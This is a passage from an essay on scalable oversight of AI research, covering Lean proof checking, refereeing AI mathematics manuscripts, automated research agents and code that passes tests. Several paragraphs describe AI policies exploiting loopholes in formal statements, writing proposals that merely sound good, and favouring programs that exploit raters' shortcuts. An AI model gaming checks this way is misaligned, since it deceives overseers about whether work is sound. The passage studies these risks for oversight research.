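3. A program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and theorems that Lean has already accepted. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

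Once Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician can trust the conclusion without reading the argument, no matter how long, ugly or persuasive it is. The mathematician still has to read the theorem and its definitions, but these may take up one page when the proof takes up hundreds. Lean therefore prevents almost all false positives caused by flawed reasoning, which worry researchers in scalable oversight.

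The mathematician still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended one. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Someone who forgets this may state a different claim from the one in the textbook. If a problem asks for a number n with a certain property and the formal version fails to exclude n = 1, an AI system may give a valid proof that n = 1 works. A policy trained to get proofs accepted would have an incentive to find such loopholes.

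Feng, Trinh and colleagues also point out that only a tiny proportion of published mathematics has been written in Lean, so an AI system that works in Lean has fewer results to build on. Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether the result is new, who deserves credit for it, or whether it matters.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asks AI systems to prove or disprove open Erdős problems in Lean, so that no referee has to check the reasoning. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems database, chose 68 of its 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. The low score suggests that many of the problems in earlier announcements, which had not been selected for difficulty, may have been much easier.

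### Easy and hard ways to be sure

Some famous results need no proof checker because people can quickly verify them. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample in three dimensions. A reader can check it by confirming that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and thought a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

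The Exponential Time Hypothesis was harder to settle. It held that every method for solving a logic problem called 3-SAT needs a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Refuting it required a faster method and a proof that the method was fast and correct on every possible input, which no number of test runs could establish. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that had been checked in Lean, which confirmed that the result was true. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and these helped people understand why it was true.

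When a result comes with neither a counterexample nor a formal proof, mathematicians have to check it by reading the argument. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), nine mathematicians verified OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture this way in May 2026 and wrote an explanation of it. That problem was famous, and few experts would do the same for an obscure one.

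### More manuscripts than referees

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof in mathematics, said about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable code.

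That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts for people to read. If each took as much expert time as a First Proof solution, about one and a half days, refereeing them all once would take some 600 working days. This estimate is rough, because the manuscripts may be easier or harder to referee. It also leaves out the search for earlier solutions, which took Google DeepMind's specialists the longest and which the other 45% need as well.

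The quick withdrawals show that someone was checking, but inferring the error rate from them would require knowing how carefully people had read the other 719. OpenAI could get a rough estimate if it randomly chose 50 of the manuscripts without formal proofs and paid specialists to referee them thoroughly. If the specialists found errors in five and missed none, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 22%.

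The number of attempts also matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced solutions or progress on roughly one in eleven. Most collections of AI results don't include the number of attempts. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) gathered 50 claims about open problems, 14 of them explicitly about Erdős problems. The collection can't show how often AI systems fail, since people rarely publish failed attempts. The paper presents it as evidence about the kinds of problems that appear in such claims, not as a count of problems solved.

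### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. An AI system may run experiments and write a convincing paper, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the experiments support the paper's conclusion. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what 24 automated research systems made available to such a reviewer. Of these, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that a result was new.

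Reviewers also need to know how many experiments the system tried before choosing what to report. Suppose an agent tests ten ideas that make no real difference and accepts any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. It has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success. If the paper describes only that experiment, even a careful reader may be unable to detect the problem.

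Physical experiments don't remove the difficulty, because someone has to interpret the measurements. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified them. Ding and colleagues also mention ChemCrow, an AI chemistry agent. Its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell ChemCrow's correct results from flawed ones.

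Experts can also misjudge an idea before anyone has tried it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues tested this with ideas for research on language models, some by experts and some by an AI model. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

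Before the work began, reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas. Afterwards, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the initial advantage disappeared. The first reviewers had judged how good the ideas sounded, and finding out whether they worked required the experiments. A policy trained on approval of proposals would learn to write attractive ones. Training on completed projects would provide a better signal, but each judgement would take weeks.

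In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that people had already investigated but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the finished work on both questions. As in First Proof, the judges had worked on the same questions themselves, so they knew what a sound answer required. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, and agents have improved since, but the study shows that an agent can complete every technical step without producing research that specialists accept.

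### Code that passes its tests

Software developers usually have automatic tests. These resemble a proof checker more than a reviewer's opinion does, but they can miss important cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark. It reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these contributions.

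Maintainers sometimes reject code that gives correct results because it breaks the project's conventions or would be hard for other people to change safely. Those rejections are false alarms if the code only has to work. But the tests accept many outputs they should reject if the aim is code that a project can maintain for years.

Reviewers may not compensate for weak tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study of experienced developers supervising coding agents. To save time, the developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, and that an agent would do what its plan described. The programming raters in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues took a similar shortcut, and training favoured programs that exploited it.

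Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI agents also makes people worse overseers. Developers who no longer write the code come to understand it less well, and those who must approve one action after another stop paying attention. Their position paper draws on studies of many kinds of automation and does not measure how quickly a reviewer's judgement declines. If the effect is large, a reviewer's accuracy at the start of a project would overstate their accuracy a year later.

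### Estimating the errors nobody found

All these records have a selection problem, because they contain only the errors that someone noticed. They include OpenAI's sign error but would omit an equally serious mistake in a manuscript that nobody had read closely. The most persuasive errors are the least likely to be recorded, so a short list of known errors may mean either that the work is good or that the reviewers are easily fooled.

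Two reviewers who work separately can give a partial estimate of what is missing. Suppose one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c errors are on both lists. If the reviewers' chances of finding an error are independent and all errors are equally easy to find, the total is about

a × b / c

For example, if one referee finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they found 14 different errors, so about one remains. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release animals, then count how many marked ones they catch again.

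The estimate is too low when the work contains errors that neither reviewer can recognise. If there are ten such errors on top of the estimated 15, the reviewers' lists don't change, and the estimate is still 15 when the true total is 25. Comparing the lists is therefore a much better way to detect carelessness than a shared lack of ability.

Organisers of a review could also plant errors in correct proofs, as McAleese and colleagues did with computer code, and mix these proofs with the AI's submissions. They would then know how many of the planted errors the referees missed. But they could only plant errors they understood, and a policy trained against referees may make kinds of mistakes that no one would think to plant.
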